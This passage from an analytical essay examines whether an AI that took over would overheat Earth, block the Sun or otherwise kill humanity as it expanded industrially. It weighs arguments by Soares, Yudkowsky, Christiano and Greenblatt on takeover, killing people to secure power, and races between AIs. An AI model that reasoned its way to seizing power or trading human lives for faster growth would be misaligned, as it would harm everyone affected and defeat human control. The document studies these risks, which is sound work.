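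Suppose that the whole shipment weighs 100,000 tonnes and that each tonne landed on Mercury requires a hundred tonnes in orbit around Earth, mostly fuel. That would take 100,000 flights of a rocket that lifts a hundred tonnes and burns about a thousand tonnes of methane. The methane would release 5×10¹⁸ J, less than 1 per cent of the energy humanity now uses in a year. Building the rockets and their cargo would take more energy, but total energy use would not come close to increasing a thousandfold.

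The objection passes this test, because an AI that wanted to leave early could do so when Earth was hardly warmer than it is today. Armstrong and Sandberg think that a major government could set up a small mining operation on Mercury now, if it were willing to pay.

But an AI might send more than the smallest shipment that would work, because a larger one would finish the swarm sooner. An AI in a hurry would therefore have a reason to build up its industry on Earth first. Heat from the launches alone would approach the lethal level only if the AI sent a hundred thousand times the minimum, or ten billion tonnes, to Mercury in a single year. The mines and factories supporting the launches would probably produce more heat, and their size would depend on how much the AI valued finishing sooner.

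### Data centres in orbit in late 2026

Companies have begun to move a little computing into space, mainly for the constant sunlight. On 1 October 2026 Google launched a prototype satellite for Project Suncatcher, its research programme on AI computing in space. Ruwitch and Brumfiel (2026), in *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space*, describe it as the size of a fridge. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*, it carries four of Google's AI chips to test how they withstand radiation and extreme temperatures. By the end of the month, one of the chips had generated a response to a prompt in orbit. Beals (2026), in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, calls this a first for the kind of chip used in data centres.

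Far larger plans are on paper. On 25 November the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellite radio links in the United States, approved SpaceX's request to launch a million satellites as data centres. Marcia Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, gives the deadlines: one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of them by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) adds that the authorisation does not specify whether SpaceX has to launch the full million. Eight other companies have plans of their own, and Chinese state media have announced an industrial-scale "Space Cloud" by 2030. On 1 December Nvidia presented a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform that it had redesigned for space with SpaceX, as Jewett (2026), in *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform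 for Space, Working With SpaceX*, reports. People in the industry still disagree about whether this is a real opportunity or "another hype cycle", as Wainscott-Sargent (2026) puts it in *Are Orbital Data Centers the Next Frontier of AI Infrastructure?*

In its application, SpaceX called the system a "first step" towards a civilisation that can "harness the Sun's full power", according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). If each of the million satellites drew 120 kilowatts, as much as a rack of current AI chips, together they would use about 0.6 per cent as much energy as humanity does now. Their power use would have to double more than fifty times to reach the Sun's full output.

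#### Cooling

A satellite, like Earth, can cool itself only by radiating, though news reports often present cooling as an advantage of space. Marcia Smith says that data centres in orbit need no water because space is so cold, and Newsweek mentions "easy thermal management". For a 120-kilowatt rack, a flat radiator at 60 °C that sheds heat from both faces needs to be about 90 square metres. Solar panels that convert a quarter of the sunlight would need about 350 square metres to power the same rack. Cooling is therefore a real burden, but a smaller one than the power supply, and it grows no faster than the computing does.

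Engineers still have to show that computing in orbit works. PPC Land's *Google targets 2027 for space based AI computing prototype launch* lists thermal management and reliability in orbit among the things Google's prototypes have to test. Radiation looks manageable so far. In Google Research's *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*, researchers describe promising results from firing a proton beam at one of their chips, although the memory was more sensitive than the other parts.

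These satellites would orbit too low to spare Earth all of their heat. SpaceX plans to fly them at 500 to 2,000 km, where Earth fills between a sixth and a third of the sphere of view around each satellite. A satellite that radiated evenly in all directions would send that share of its heat to Earth. This makes no practical difference for a million satellites, but it would for an industry thousands of times larger than today's, unless the builder angled the radiators away from Earth or chose much higher orbits.

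#### Launch cost

According to PPC Land, the price of reaching orbit fell from about $54,500 per kilogram in 1981 to about $1,500 in 2021. At the 2021 price, lifting one 1.4-tonne rack costs $2.1 million, not counting its panels and radiators. Lifting enough racks to use 2.1×10¹⁶ W would cost about 3,000 times the world's annual economic output.

Dollar prices would not limit an AI that owned all the factories, but launches would still take energy. A large methane rocket releases about 500 megajoules for each kilogram it puts into low orbit, and a running rack gives off 86 watts per kilogram, so launching a rack heats Earth as much as running it on the ground for 67 days. Running the rack in orbit for several years therefore avoids most of the heat it would have released on the ground.

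That advantage disappears if growth is fast enough. If an orbiting industry doubled every month, most of its machines would be new. If they all came from Earth, launching them would release more heat than running them on the ground, and making them would add to that heat. To protect Earth from very rapid growth, an AI would have to move its mines and factories into space as well as its computers, which none of the 2026 projects attempts.

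### Why an AI need not choose

Soares answered the objection in *But why would the AI kill us?* in 2023. He imagines someone asking why an AI would bother with Earth when the rest of the universe holds so much more energy, and replies that comparing the two is a mistake. He argues that an AI indifferent to people would take energy from Earth's living things as well as from the Sun, as long as it got more energy out of the living things than it spent collecting it.

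Soares recalls, without having rechecked the calculation, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. Freitas's estimate of 10²³ J for the whole biosphere gives a similar ratio. The Sun emits that much energy in about a quarter of a millisecond. On Soares's argument, though, even this small gain is enough reason for the AI to burn the biosphere if it sees no reason not to.

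Yudkowsky gave much the same answer on Bankless. He agreed that an AI could leave people alone if it wanted to, but said that one without that wish would start colonising the universe slightly sooner if it first used the easily reached energy on Earth. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares people to chimpanzees. Humans already have plenty of land but still destroy chimpanzee habitat, because they can take more land without giving up what they have. The page adds that even an AI that wanted only a few solar systems would have to start on Earth, and could kill people simply because they live there.

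This reasoning is sound for an AI that gives no weight to people. Earth would still have value to it even if there were better sites elsewhere, so the size of the universe does not by itself protect us. Moving into space first might only postpone the danger, because Earth has about 18 times Mercury's mass, and an AI that had finished with Mercury could return for Earth's metal.

We can infer much less from the argument about how much industry an AI would build on Earth, or how soon. An AI could eventually build both on Earth and in space, but while machines are scarce, it has to decide where each one would add most to growth. At first that would usually be Earth, which has working factories, roads, ports and nearby supplies. Later, as cooling became harder on a hotter planet and factories in space multiplied, new machines would increasingly add more in space. Soares's argument doesn't show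 whether that change would come before or after the tenth doubling. Competition would delay it, because an AI that left early would leave Earth's factories to its rivals.

In the comments under Soares's post, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, partly supported the thermal scenario. He thought Soares had badly overstated the case for human extinction, chiefly because an AI might care about people a little and would lose very little by sparing them. But he found it easier to believe, and "much more important", that the by-products of rapid industrialisation could wreck Earth's climate than that a Dyson sphere could take its sunlight. So he expected an AI in a hurry to do serious harm on Earth before any move into space was complete.

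### Freezing under a Dyson swarm

Soares also argued that an AI could kill people by moving its industry into space. If it surrounded the Sun with collectors, the biosphere would freeze, even if the AI had left everything on Earth alone.

Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would certainly block Earth's sunlight, because it sits at Mercury's distance from the Sun, inside Earth's orbit, and has enough collectors to cover the whole sky as seen from the Sun. People would have little warning, since the swarm doubles every eight months and would go from blocking a tenth of the sunlight to blocking all of it in just over two years. Losing a tenth, with nothing to replace it, would cool Earth by about 7 K, which is more than Earth has warmed since the last ice age.

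If no energy reached Earth, the land would freeze within weeks. The top hundred metres of the sea would cool to the freezing point in about a year, and the deep ocean would stay liquid under the ice for at least centuries.

Whether Earth would freeze depends on where the swarm sends its waste heat. Nearly all the sunlight it captured would become heat. A complete swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun that radiated this heat evenly would glow in the infrared at about 630 K, and Earth would receive as much power from it as it now receives from the Sun. The planet would be dark, but it would not freeze. Plants would die for lack of light, and people would soon run out of food.

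For Earth to freeze, the swarm would have to send its heat elsewhere. This might happen by chance, for example if the AI beamed most of the power to machines far from the Sun, or pointed its radiators away from the plane of the planets' orbits. Soares's conclusion that people would die holds in either case, though the cold he describes is only one way they could die.

#### Leaving a gap for Earth

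An AI that wanted to keep Earth alive could leave a gap in the swarm. Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, but the gap would have to be a much larger share of the swarm because the Sun is 1.4 million km across. For people on Earth to see the whole Sun, the opening at Mercury's distance must be about 860,000 km wide, which is one part in 73,000 of the swarm's area. Most of the light passing through would miss Earth, and more collectors further out could catch it.

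The gap also has to follow Earth, which takes a year to go round the Sun. Collectors at Mercury's distance take 88 days, so different collectors would keep drifting into it. Each one could turn edge-on for the five hours or so it took to pass between the Sun and Earth. That would be simpler than leaving a permanent empty band all the way round, in the plane of Earth's orbit. The band would take up about 0.7 per cent of the area, but ordinary collectors could not stay out of it, because every free orbit around the Sun crosses that plane twice or lies within it.

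A gap for sunlight would not be enough to keep Earth livable if the rest of the swarm kept radiating evenly. Earth would receive its normal sunlight plus about as much power again in infrared. By the simple heat balance, doubling the heat that Earth absorbs would warm its surface to about 69 °C. The AI would have to let the sunlight through and steer the swarm's waste heat away from Earth for as long as the swarm existed.

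## Objection: the heating would be brief and Earth cheap to spare

An AI that began its industrial expansion on Earth might soon move it off Earth, which gives critics of the thermal scenario two objections. The physical objection is that water takes a great deal of heat to warm, so a short burst of industry might end before the oceans had warmed much. The economic objection is that if heating Earth saves the AI only a few days or months, even a slight reason to keep people alive could outweigh the gain. Only the economic objection assumes that the AI has at least some motive to spare people.

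### How much heat fits into a short window

If industry heats Earth for decades, the temperature depends on the balance between the heat Earth gains and the heat it radiates to space. Balbi and Lingam use that balance for civilisations whose energy use grows by about 1 per cent a year and whose planets become uninhabitable within about a thousand years, which is ample time for the sea to reach the temperature the balance sets. If the heating lasts only a few months, the sea can't reach that temperature, and the warming depends on how much heat industry releases in total and how much air and water that heat warms.

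A warming of 10 K makes a convenient example:

1. The atmosphere weighs about 5.1×10¹⁸ kg, and each kilogram takes about 1,000 J to warm by 1 K. Warming all of it by 10 K takes 5×10²² J.
2. The top 50 metres of the ocean, roughly the layer that wind keeps stirred, weighs about 1.8×10¹⁹ kg. Seawater takes about 4,000 J per kilogram, so this layer needs 7.4×10²³ J.
3. Together they need about 8×10²³ J.
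4. To release that much in a month, industry must run at 3×10¹⁷ W, about 16,000 times present energy use. To release it in a year, industry must run at 2.5×10¹⁶ W, about 1,300 times present use.

This leaves out the heat that escapes to space during that period. The loss is only about 3 per cent over a month, but over a year it raises the requirement from 1,300 to about 1,800 times present use.

The same method works for the other two senses of "boiling the oceans". Bringing the surface to 100 °C means warming the air and the top 50 metres of sea by 85 K and evaporating enough water to add an atmosphere of steam, which takes about 1.9×10²⁵ J in all. Ocean loss takes 3.7×10²⁷ J. In multiples of present energy use, and again ignoring losses, the power needed is:

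| Length of window | 10 K of warming | Surface at 100 °C | Ocean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day | 490,000 | 11 million | 2.3 billion |
| A month | 16,000 | 370,000 | 75 million |
| A year | 1,300 | 31,000 | 6 million |

The objection therefore has some force even against lethal warming. At 11,000 times present energy use, which would eventually bring the surface to 100 °C, the upper ocean would be only about 7 K warmer after a month. People on land would have less time than one would estimate from these figures, because the air accounts for only about a fifteenth of the heat in the example and would warm first wherever the machines stood.

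A self-copying industry also releases heat at a higher rate as it grows. If it doubles at regular intervals, half of all the heat it has released comes from the latest doubling. If it doubled every month and the AI shut it down on the day it reached the lethal level of 2.1×10¹⁶ W, the air and upper ocean would have warmed by only about 1 K. With a doubling every year, they would have warmed by about 6 K. For an industry that stops at a given size, faster growth is safer because the machines spend less time running.

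The weak point in this argument is its assumption that the industry on Earth would shut down. When growth moves elsewhere, the machines on Earth may keep running, and an AI that gave no weight to people would have no reason to switch off factories that still worked. If the industry that doubled every month stopped growing at the lethal level but kept running, the warming would pass 6 K about a year later and approach 12 K in the years after that. A short period of growth on Earth protects people only if the AI also turns its machines off, removes them, or stops building well below the lethal level.

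Vaporising the oceans in a month would take 1.4×10²¹ W, far more than the lethal level. Even with nanomachines that handled 10 kilowatts per kilogram, that would require nearly a tonne of machinery on every square metre of land. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the AI boil the oceans by using them as coolant, and *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the book's website, repeats the idea and adds that leaving Earth's resources unused would slow the AI down. But the oceans can absorb only as much heat as the Sun gives off in ten seconds. An industry at the lethal level would take more than five thousand years to boil them away, and one big enough to do it in a month would probably have better places to put its machines.

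If the heating is brief, the claim still holds up fairly well in the sense of lethal warming, provided that the industry is very large or its machines keep running. Heating the surface to 100 °C would take several years, or tens of thousands of times present energy use. In the sense of ocean loss, the claim fails if the heating lasts only months, under any assumption that makes the AI's choice of Earth look sensible.

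### How much time heating Earth would gain

According to the economic objection, an AI could make Earth unlivable but would gain little by doing so. Christiano argued this in a 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, where he complained that the discussion lacked numbers. He guessed that keeping Earth livable enough for humans to survive would slow the AI down by something "more like a month than a year". He added that under MIRI's picture of AI development, which he found implausible, the delay would be hours or days.

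The LessWrong contributor who explained how fusion could boil the oceans similarly estimated that boiling them would speed up an AI's growth by several years at most. The contributor's median guess was several days, "virtually no time", but a few months also seemed plausible to them.

Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 Redwood Research essay, *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, distinguishes between keeping people physically alive and preserving Earth, which the earlier estimates combined. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Preserving Earth would take longer. In the comments under the essay, Greenblatt estimates that doing more of the growth in space to avoid destroying the planet would cause a delay of less than three years, and probably less than one.

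These guesses come without a model of the growth, but a simple model reproduces their range. Suppose an AI holds its industry on Earth to a tenth of the size it would otherwise have reached. It then has to make up a little over three doublings in space. If industry doubles every six months on Earth and every year in space, the AI loses about 20 months. If the doubling times are two weeks and a month, it loses about seven weeks, and if they are half a day and a day, it loses about 40 hours. If industry can grow as fast in space as on Earth, the AI loses almost no time.

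This explains why Christiano thought MIRI's assumptions implied the shortest delay. An AI that can build faster can overheat Earth sooner, but it also gains less by doing so. If defenders of the thermal scenario assume extremely fast growth, they also imply that the AI would give up very little by sparing Earth.

A delay of only hours does seem too short. A rocket takes about three days to reach the Moon, so the AI would need working factories in space before it held back on Earth. The estimates also depend on how quickly an industry could establish itself in space. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) urges people to think harder about that question.

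#### What a month costs an AI with cosmic ambitions

A delay matters to a patient AI that means to use as much of the universe as it can reach, because the universe is expanding and every year more galaxies become permanently unreachable from Earth. Greenblatt estimates that the delay from keeping people alive would reduce such AIs' long-run resources by well under a billionth. Christiano estimates that an AI could gain between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion by killing everyone.

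Cosmology supports these figures. Something that left Earth today at nearly the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies now within about 16.5 billion light-years. Leaving a year later shortens that distance by about one light-year. Because volume grows as the cube of distance, the reachable volume shrinks by three parts in 16.5 billion, or about one part in 5.5 billion. A month's delay therefore shrinks it by one part in 66 billion, and three years' delay by one part in 1.8 billion. Christiano's trillionth corresponds to about two days of delay.

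Christiano pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's annual income is only about $100. Most societies would spend far more than that to preserve the environment, avoid the deaths of strangers, or even treat fictional characters well. An AI would have to care remarkably little about people not to give up a comparable share of its resources for them.

### Shelters on a boiling planet

An AI might spare people but not Earth, since that could take fewer resources. Greenblatt notes that an AI with an extremely small motive to keep people alive might still boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while people lived in shelters. It might instead scan people's brains and run them as software, or "uploads", which Greenblatt thinks might take about a trillionth of its resources, compared with something under a billionth for preserving Earth.

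A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* doubted that the AI could shelter people with so little sacrifice. The commenter suggested that its big early decision would be whether to build with Earth's materials at full speed or to start on the Moon and then Mercury, where delays would be harder to avoid. Greenblatt replied that the AI need not decide at the outset. It could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build the shelters, move people into them, and then finish expanding on Earth. If the environment became dangerous before people were sheltered, it could pause.

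The AI's industry would have enough energy to keep everyone alive in shelters. At 100 watts each, eight billion people need 800 gigawatts of food energy. Growing food under lamps and cooling the shelters would take much more, but even 10 kilowatts per person comes to 8×10¹³ W, less than half a per cent of what an industry at the lethal level uses. Moving everyone indoors before the heat kills them would be harder. An industry that doubled every week would leave little time for that unless the AI planned it in advance.

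In the discussion of Yudkowsky's sunlight essay, another commenter was less hopeful about an AI that cared about each person only to the value of a dollar. The commenter argued that air, food and protection from the environment would no longer be free on a planet that machines were taking apart, and that a dollar would not buy a place in a space habitat. This is a fair warning against assuming that any amount of concern would be enough. But the relevant comparison is between what the AI is willing to give up and what the shelters would require, which Greenblatt's estimates suggest is tiny for a patient AI.

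If the AI also cared about other animals, shelters for people would not be enough. Rebuilding the ecosystems of whales or chimpanzees indoors would be a far larger job, so the AI might find it simplest to leave Earth alone, which would save people too. Or it might decide that saving the animals would take too many resources.

People might survive in shelters even if Earth lost its oceans. An AI that gave some weight to people might therefore still do everything the thermal scenario describes.

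### Would an AI care enough to pay?

The remaining dispute has little to do with heat. Greenblatt agrees with Soares that AIs with total power and no motive to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. They disagree about whether AIs with that much power would have a small motive to spare people, and whether it would be enough.

#### Seventy-seven dollars

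The best-known argument that a small loss is not reason enough for an AI to spare Earth comes from Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Earth receives one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would have to give up at least that share of its energy to let this light through. The same share of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault will not send you $77 merely because he would hardly notice the loss.

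People probably couldn't buy the sunlight either, because they would have to offer the AI something worth more to it than whatever it could make with that sunlight. The economic principle of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even when one makes everything more cheaply. Yudkowsky points out that it doesn't show that the stronger country gains more by trading than by taking the weaker one's land.

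One reader objected to the example because Arnault has given tens of millions of dollars to charity, so someone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another put the total at about $100 million, which is around 0.06 per cent of $170 billion and more than a million times the share Earth would need. Others thought the analogy misrepresented the request, since people would be asking to keep something they already had. They thought Arnault probably would pay $77 to prevent the extinction of a harmless alien species.

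A defender of the essay answered that this objection takes humanity's special status for granted. Charitable people choose their causes, and an advanced AI might see humans as one of a long line of predecessors, including many earlier AIs that could each ask for an Earth of their own. This is a good reason not to assume that a generous AI would be generous to people. But humans would be a prominent candidate for the generosity of an AI that learned from human writing and was trained to serve people, though it might still not care about them.

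Yudkowsky had anticipated some of this and aimed the essay only at people who think the size of the Solar System will protect us even if nobody has made the AI care. Yudkowsky argues that any prediction about how Arnault will spend $77 depends almost entirely on what Arnault wants. The essay succeeds against the view it targets. But, as one commenter complained, it doesn't answer Christiano's argument that an AI might well have at least a slight desire to spare us. The same commenter said that Shulman agreed with almost all of Christiano's comment.

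An AI would also give up less by leaving people sunlight than by delaying its industry. Greenblatt reckons that giving people a whole star in the long term would take far less than 10⁻²⁰ of an AI's resources. A month's delay at the start would lose it more than a billion times as much. If an AI's concern for people did prove too weak to protect them, this would be more likely to happen early on, while its industry was heating Earth, than later, when it was deciding what to do with the Sun.

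#### A billionth of the cosmos is still a galaxy

Another reply is that the AI's loss should not be judged as a fraction of its resources. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* supposed that the AI must give up one galaxy out of a billion to preserve Earth. That share is tiny, but it contains a hundred billion stars, with which the AI could do a great deal. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI that slightly preferred to have people around might still choose the galaxy every time.

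Greenblatt answered that this describes a slight preference, whereas the economic objection relies on the AI being willing to give up a certain fraction of what it has, even after learning how rich it is. Humans often behave this way. Greenblatt thinks that even people who try to do the most good probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. Greenblatt conceded that an AI that cared only about how matter ended up arranged would not keep people alive, because it would have no reason to treat the matter they were using as theirs.

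A critic replied that thinking in fractions is a human failing, a form of insensitivity to large numbers that would handicap a superintelligence in other tasks. Some human charity may reflect this failing, but it doesn't follow that a superintelligence would need the same handicap to spare Earth, because keeping a promise or declining to kill someone for profit doesn't require a mistake about numbers. An agent can know exactly how much a galaxy is worth and still refuse to kill for it. Arguments about scale can't settle whether training would produce such an agent, because that is a question about the AI's motives.

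The most careful sceptic in the thread accepted that it would be odd for an AI not to care about people at all, but argued that it might care just as much about a vast number of other things, which together would outweigh people. Or it might choose the best use for each block of resources separately, and sparing people might never quite come first. The sceptic concluded that people's survival is more likely because sparing them would take few resources, but that this doesn't show it is more likely than not.

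#### Weak preferences that come out wrong

Soares's main reply to Greenblatt is that an AI's weak preferences about humans would probably get distorted, and that existing people would probably not be the best way to satisfy them. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the full argument. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that an AI has acquired a preference for "free people getting what they want" and will spend a millionth or a billionth of the universe on it. They still expect a bad result, because the AI's other preferences would interfere with this one. Humans who love nature might remove the parasites that eat animals alive if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change humans too.

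Yudkowsky and Soares also list ways in which such a preference might go wrong without any interference. The AI might grant every wish, so that humanity ends the first time someone wishes for it to end. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s. It might count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematode worms, or it might put digital copies of people in a simulation where the first to master the system becomes a permanent dictator. They call these examples rather than predictions. They argue that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target that hasty development is unlikely to hit.

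In the comments, Greenblatt defended a less demanding kind of concern, respect for what existing intelligent beings want. Humans have some of it, and Greenblatt thinks AIs are reasonably likely to acquire a little from ordinary commercial training. One critic called this generalising from a single species. Another said that if developers could reliably produce an AI that respected people's wishes, they would already have solved most of the alignment problem. But the economic objection requires only a fair chance that an AI would have this concern in a weak form.

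The distortion argument is a strong reason not to expect a good future from an AI's slight concern for people, but a weaker reason to expect lethal warming. In most of the futures that Yudkowsky and Soares list, living people survive the industrial expansion and something terrible happens to them afterwards. An AI that intended to grant wishes or freeze human values would first have to keep people from overheating. The exceptions are the nematodes and the digital copies, which the AI could provide for without keeping Earth comfortable for human bodies.

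#### Being paid to care

An AI might also spare people in exchange for something from another party. Greenblatt suggests that it might do so in case it later meets aliens who value humanity and would reward it, or as part of acausal trade, in which parties that cannot communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return. In the comments, Greenblatt attributes about 60 per cent of the chance of slight concern for people to some kind of trade and 40 per cent to the AI's own preferences.

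The reply is that some aliens might pay for free people on a living planet, but others might want a perfect copy in storage, which would be easier to sell to a wide range of customers. Soares doesn't rule out that an AI would sell copies of people to aliens, but thinks most versions of this would include a step that most people would call death. Trade therefore protects information about people more than it protects the climate they live in.

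Greenblatt's essay puts the chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85 per cent, and the chance that a small motive would fail to prevent mass death from industrial expansion at about 20 per cent. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is therefore roughly 70 per cent. Greenblatt was slightly less optimistic in the later comments, estimating a 35 per cent chance or so that AIs would themselves care enough to devote more than one ten-billionth of their resources to people. Greenblatt put the chance that trade would give them reason to do so at about 75 per cent, provided that they cared about acausal trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome. By the cosmological calculation, a delay of about six and a half months would use up one ten-billionth of their resources. Greenblatt's estimates suggest that this is long enough to shelter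 people, but perhaps not to preserve Earth.

Nobody can check these probabilities against evidence, and Greenblatt calls the essay "pretty low-effort notes". They are mainly useful for showing that the answer depends heavily on the chance that an AI cares at all, and little on whether the delay is a week or a month.

### When a few days matter

Even an AI with slight concern for people might not spare Earth. Greenblatt grants three exceptions, and the simplest is impatience. An AI would lose very little from a month's delay only if it valued resources in the far future as much as resources now. If it discounted the future by 5 per cent a year, as human investors often do, it would lose about 0.4 per cent of everything it valued, nearly 300 million times what a patient AI would lose. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs would be less likely to take over, because they would gain less from a victory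 that took years and would have more reason to accept a deal with people.

An AI might also care slightly about keeping people alive and never act on it. People and organisations are bad at pursuing very small aims that need few resources and are unrelated to their main work, because even noticing such an aim and arranging to meet it takes effort. Greenblatt considers it plausible but unlikely that an AI would know it had this slight wish and never act on it. An AI planning an industry across a whole planet would have to think about heat anyway, which makes this oversight harder to believe.

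The most serious exception is a race between AIs. A delay that barely reduces what the AIs gain in total can leave one of them with almost none of it. Suppose that two AIs have industries of the same size, each doubling every week, and one pauses for a week to protect people. Its rival's industry is then twice as large as its own, and its share of the total falls from a half to a third. If it falls a little over three doublings behind, its share drops to about a tenth. An AI that would readily give up a billionth of the cosmos to protect people would have to care far more about them to accept a loss that large. Christiano considered conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

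Yudkowsky and Soares can make little use of competition between AIs to answer this objection. In his reply to Christiano, Soares said he did not expect drawn-out fights over resources, because a single AI could probably gain a decisive advantage quickly. If so, the winning AI would have no rival forcing it to hurry, and the case for lethal warming would depend almost entirely on that AI being indifferent or impatient. Christiano and Greenblatt take a lasting race more seriously, but they also think it more likely that an AI would care a little about humans.

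Rival AIs would also have a reason to agree on a limit. If they all held back equally, each would keep its share and the only loss would be a delay. The LessWrong contributor who expected boiling the oceans to save only days also expected peace by the time anyone could do it, because better technology would make it easier to negotiate and to keep commitments. A limit on industry at Earth's surface would be relatively easy to monitor, since industry near the lethal level would give off far too much infrared radiation to hide. Enforcing the limit would be harder, because an AI might expect to win outright before the others could respond.

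## Objection: people would die of something else first

Waste heat reaches the lethal level only after energy use has doubled about ten times. An AI with no concern for people would have many chances to kill them before that, on purpose or by accident. If it did, the planet might still overheat, but people would already be dead. Two of Yudkowsky's three routes to extinction don't involve heat.

### Killing to secure a takeover

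The earliest danger is that AIs kill people to win or keep power. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives the same motive as MIRI's position statement, which is that people might build a rival superintelligence. Soares thinks getting rid of people would be easier for the AI than watching them closely enough to prevent this. A commenter disagreed, arguing that even several superintelligent guards per person would use few resources compared with keeping that person alive.

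This motive is strongest early on. While AIs still need people to run mines and power stations, a massacre would ruin their supplies. Once they can do without human workers, they may still fear people, but less so as their industry grows. In the comments under Soares's post, Christiano grants that a weak AI might find killing most people the easiest way to prevail. He argues that human resistance would hardly matter to a very powerful one, since even a moderately advanced civilisation could devote less than a trillionth of its resources to security and face less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humanity. An AI that killed people for its own safety would therefore probably do so long before Earth was hot.

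Some readers of Greenblatt's Redwood Research essay consider this the most likely way for humanity to end, including one who called it "the most plausible pathway to total or near-total extinction by far". An AI only slightly more capable than all of humanity would have to guard against sabotage, attack or a competing AI, and every later step of its plan would be simpler if people were gone.

Greenblatt replied that human coups are surprisingly bloodless, and that avoiding bloodshed is often the best strategy for those who stage them. Readers objected that coup leaders want a population to rule, while an AI would not. Greenblatt pointed out that rulers of countries rich in minerals need very few citizens. Another reader answered that those rulers still have to sell the minerals and that a massacre brings sanctions, whereas an AI that planned to take over the world would not need customers.

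The readers are more convincing about coups, but Greenblatt has another argument that does not depend on coups. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the AIs build up their power gradually. Killing people early would have provoked a stronger response, and by the end killing them made almost no difference to the AIs' prospects. An AI might also want human allies for a while, and killing 90 per cent of people instead of 30 per cent might not improve its chances. This argument is persuasive about an AI that is already winning and can wait, but less so about one that expects people to discover its plans or a rival to move first. Greenblatt accepts that if many rogue AIs existed, at least one would be more likely to gain from mass killing, and that failed takeovers could also kill many people.

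### Losing land, food and living matter

If AIs took power without killing most people, the next danger would come from their industry's need for space. A solar-powered industry could cover all the world's cropland after five doublings. The world's grain stocks would last roughly three or four months, so if an industry that doubled every year took the farmland, most people would starve years before the heat became lethal.

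An industry that ran on fusion or fission could leave much more land free, depending on how tightly the AI packed its machines. At 10 kilowatts per square metre, which a hall full of current AI racks can exceed, the computers of an industry at the lethal level would fit in an area the size of Saudi Arabia. Mines and power plants would need more land, but much farmland could survive until the climate changed. Heat is therefore most likely to kill people first if the industry is compact, runs on nuclear energy, and belongs to AIs that won power without much violence.

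The AI might also use living things as raw material. Soares quotes Yudkowsky's line that people "are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Used as fuel, the bodies of everyone alive would supply only about 4×10¹⁸ J of chemical energy, enough to run an industry at the lethal level for about three minutes. On Freitas's estimate, the whole biosphere would fuel such an industry for eight weeks.

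Burned as fuel, the biosphere would meet today's energy use for about 170 years, so it would be most useful to an AI whose industry was still small. But that AI would also have coal and gas, which are easier to collect and burn, so harvesting the biosphere for energy is unlikely to come first. An AI that did harvest it would destroy everyone's food, even if it left people themselves alone. Blocking the Sun with a Dyson swarm would usually come later still, because dimming the Sun by even a tenth would take about 41 doublings of present energy use.

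### How much heat people can bear

Heat would begin to kill people well before industry reached the lethal level. The body has to keep its core near 37 °C, and in very hot air it can lose heat only by evaporating sweat. Researchers therefore often measure heat by wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature that evaporation can produce at a given air temperature and humidity.

The best-known limit, a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C for about six hours, comes from *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress* (Sherwood and Huber, 2010). Skin has to stay a little cooler than the core for heat to flow outwards, and above a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C even a person drenched in sweat in front of a fan can't cool it enough. *Greatly enhanced risk to humans* (Vecellio, Kong and colleagues, 2023) uses lower limits from later laboratory tests on young, healthy volunteers who were barely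 moving. In humid air, the volunteers' core temperatures began to climb without levelling off at a wet-bulb temperature of about 30.6 °C, and in hotter, drier air the threshold was lower. Crossing the threshold is not immediately dangerous, but staying above it for about six hours could cause illness or even death.

*Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance* (2026) explains that the two figures are compatible because the 35 °C limit assumes nearly ideal cooling, while real people wear clothes, move about and have limited airflow. The theoretical limit is also uncertain. *HomoTherm* (2026) compared four models, and one put the limit of survival at 35 °C while the other three put it above 37 °C. The first model fixes skin temperature at 35 °C, whereas HomoTherm lets both skin and core warm up.

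Filingeri and Koch Esteves (2025), in *How hot is too hot for people?*, review several models and give limits as ordinary air temperatures. At 50 per cent humidity, indoors and with almost no breeze, they are:

| Limit | Young adults | Aged 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Light housework becomes unsustainable | 36.5 °C | 32.5 °C |
| The body can no longer shed its heat during minimal activity | 39.5 °C | 36.7 °C |
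| Core temperature reaches 43 °C within three to six hours, at rest | 43.3 °C | 42.5 °C |

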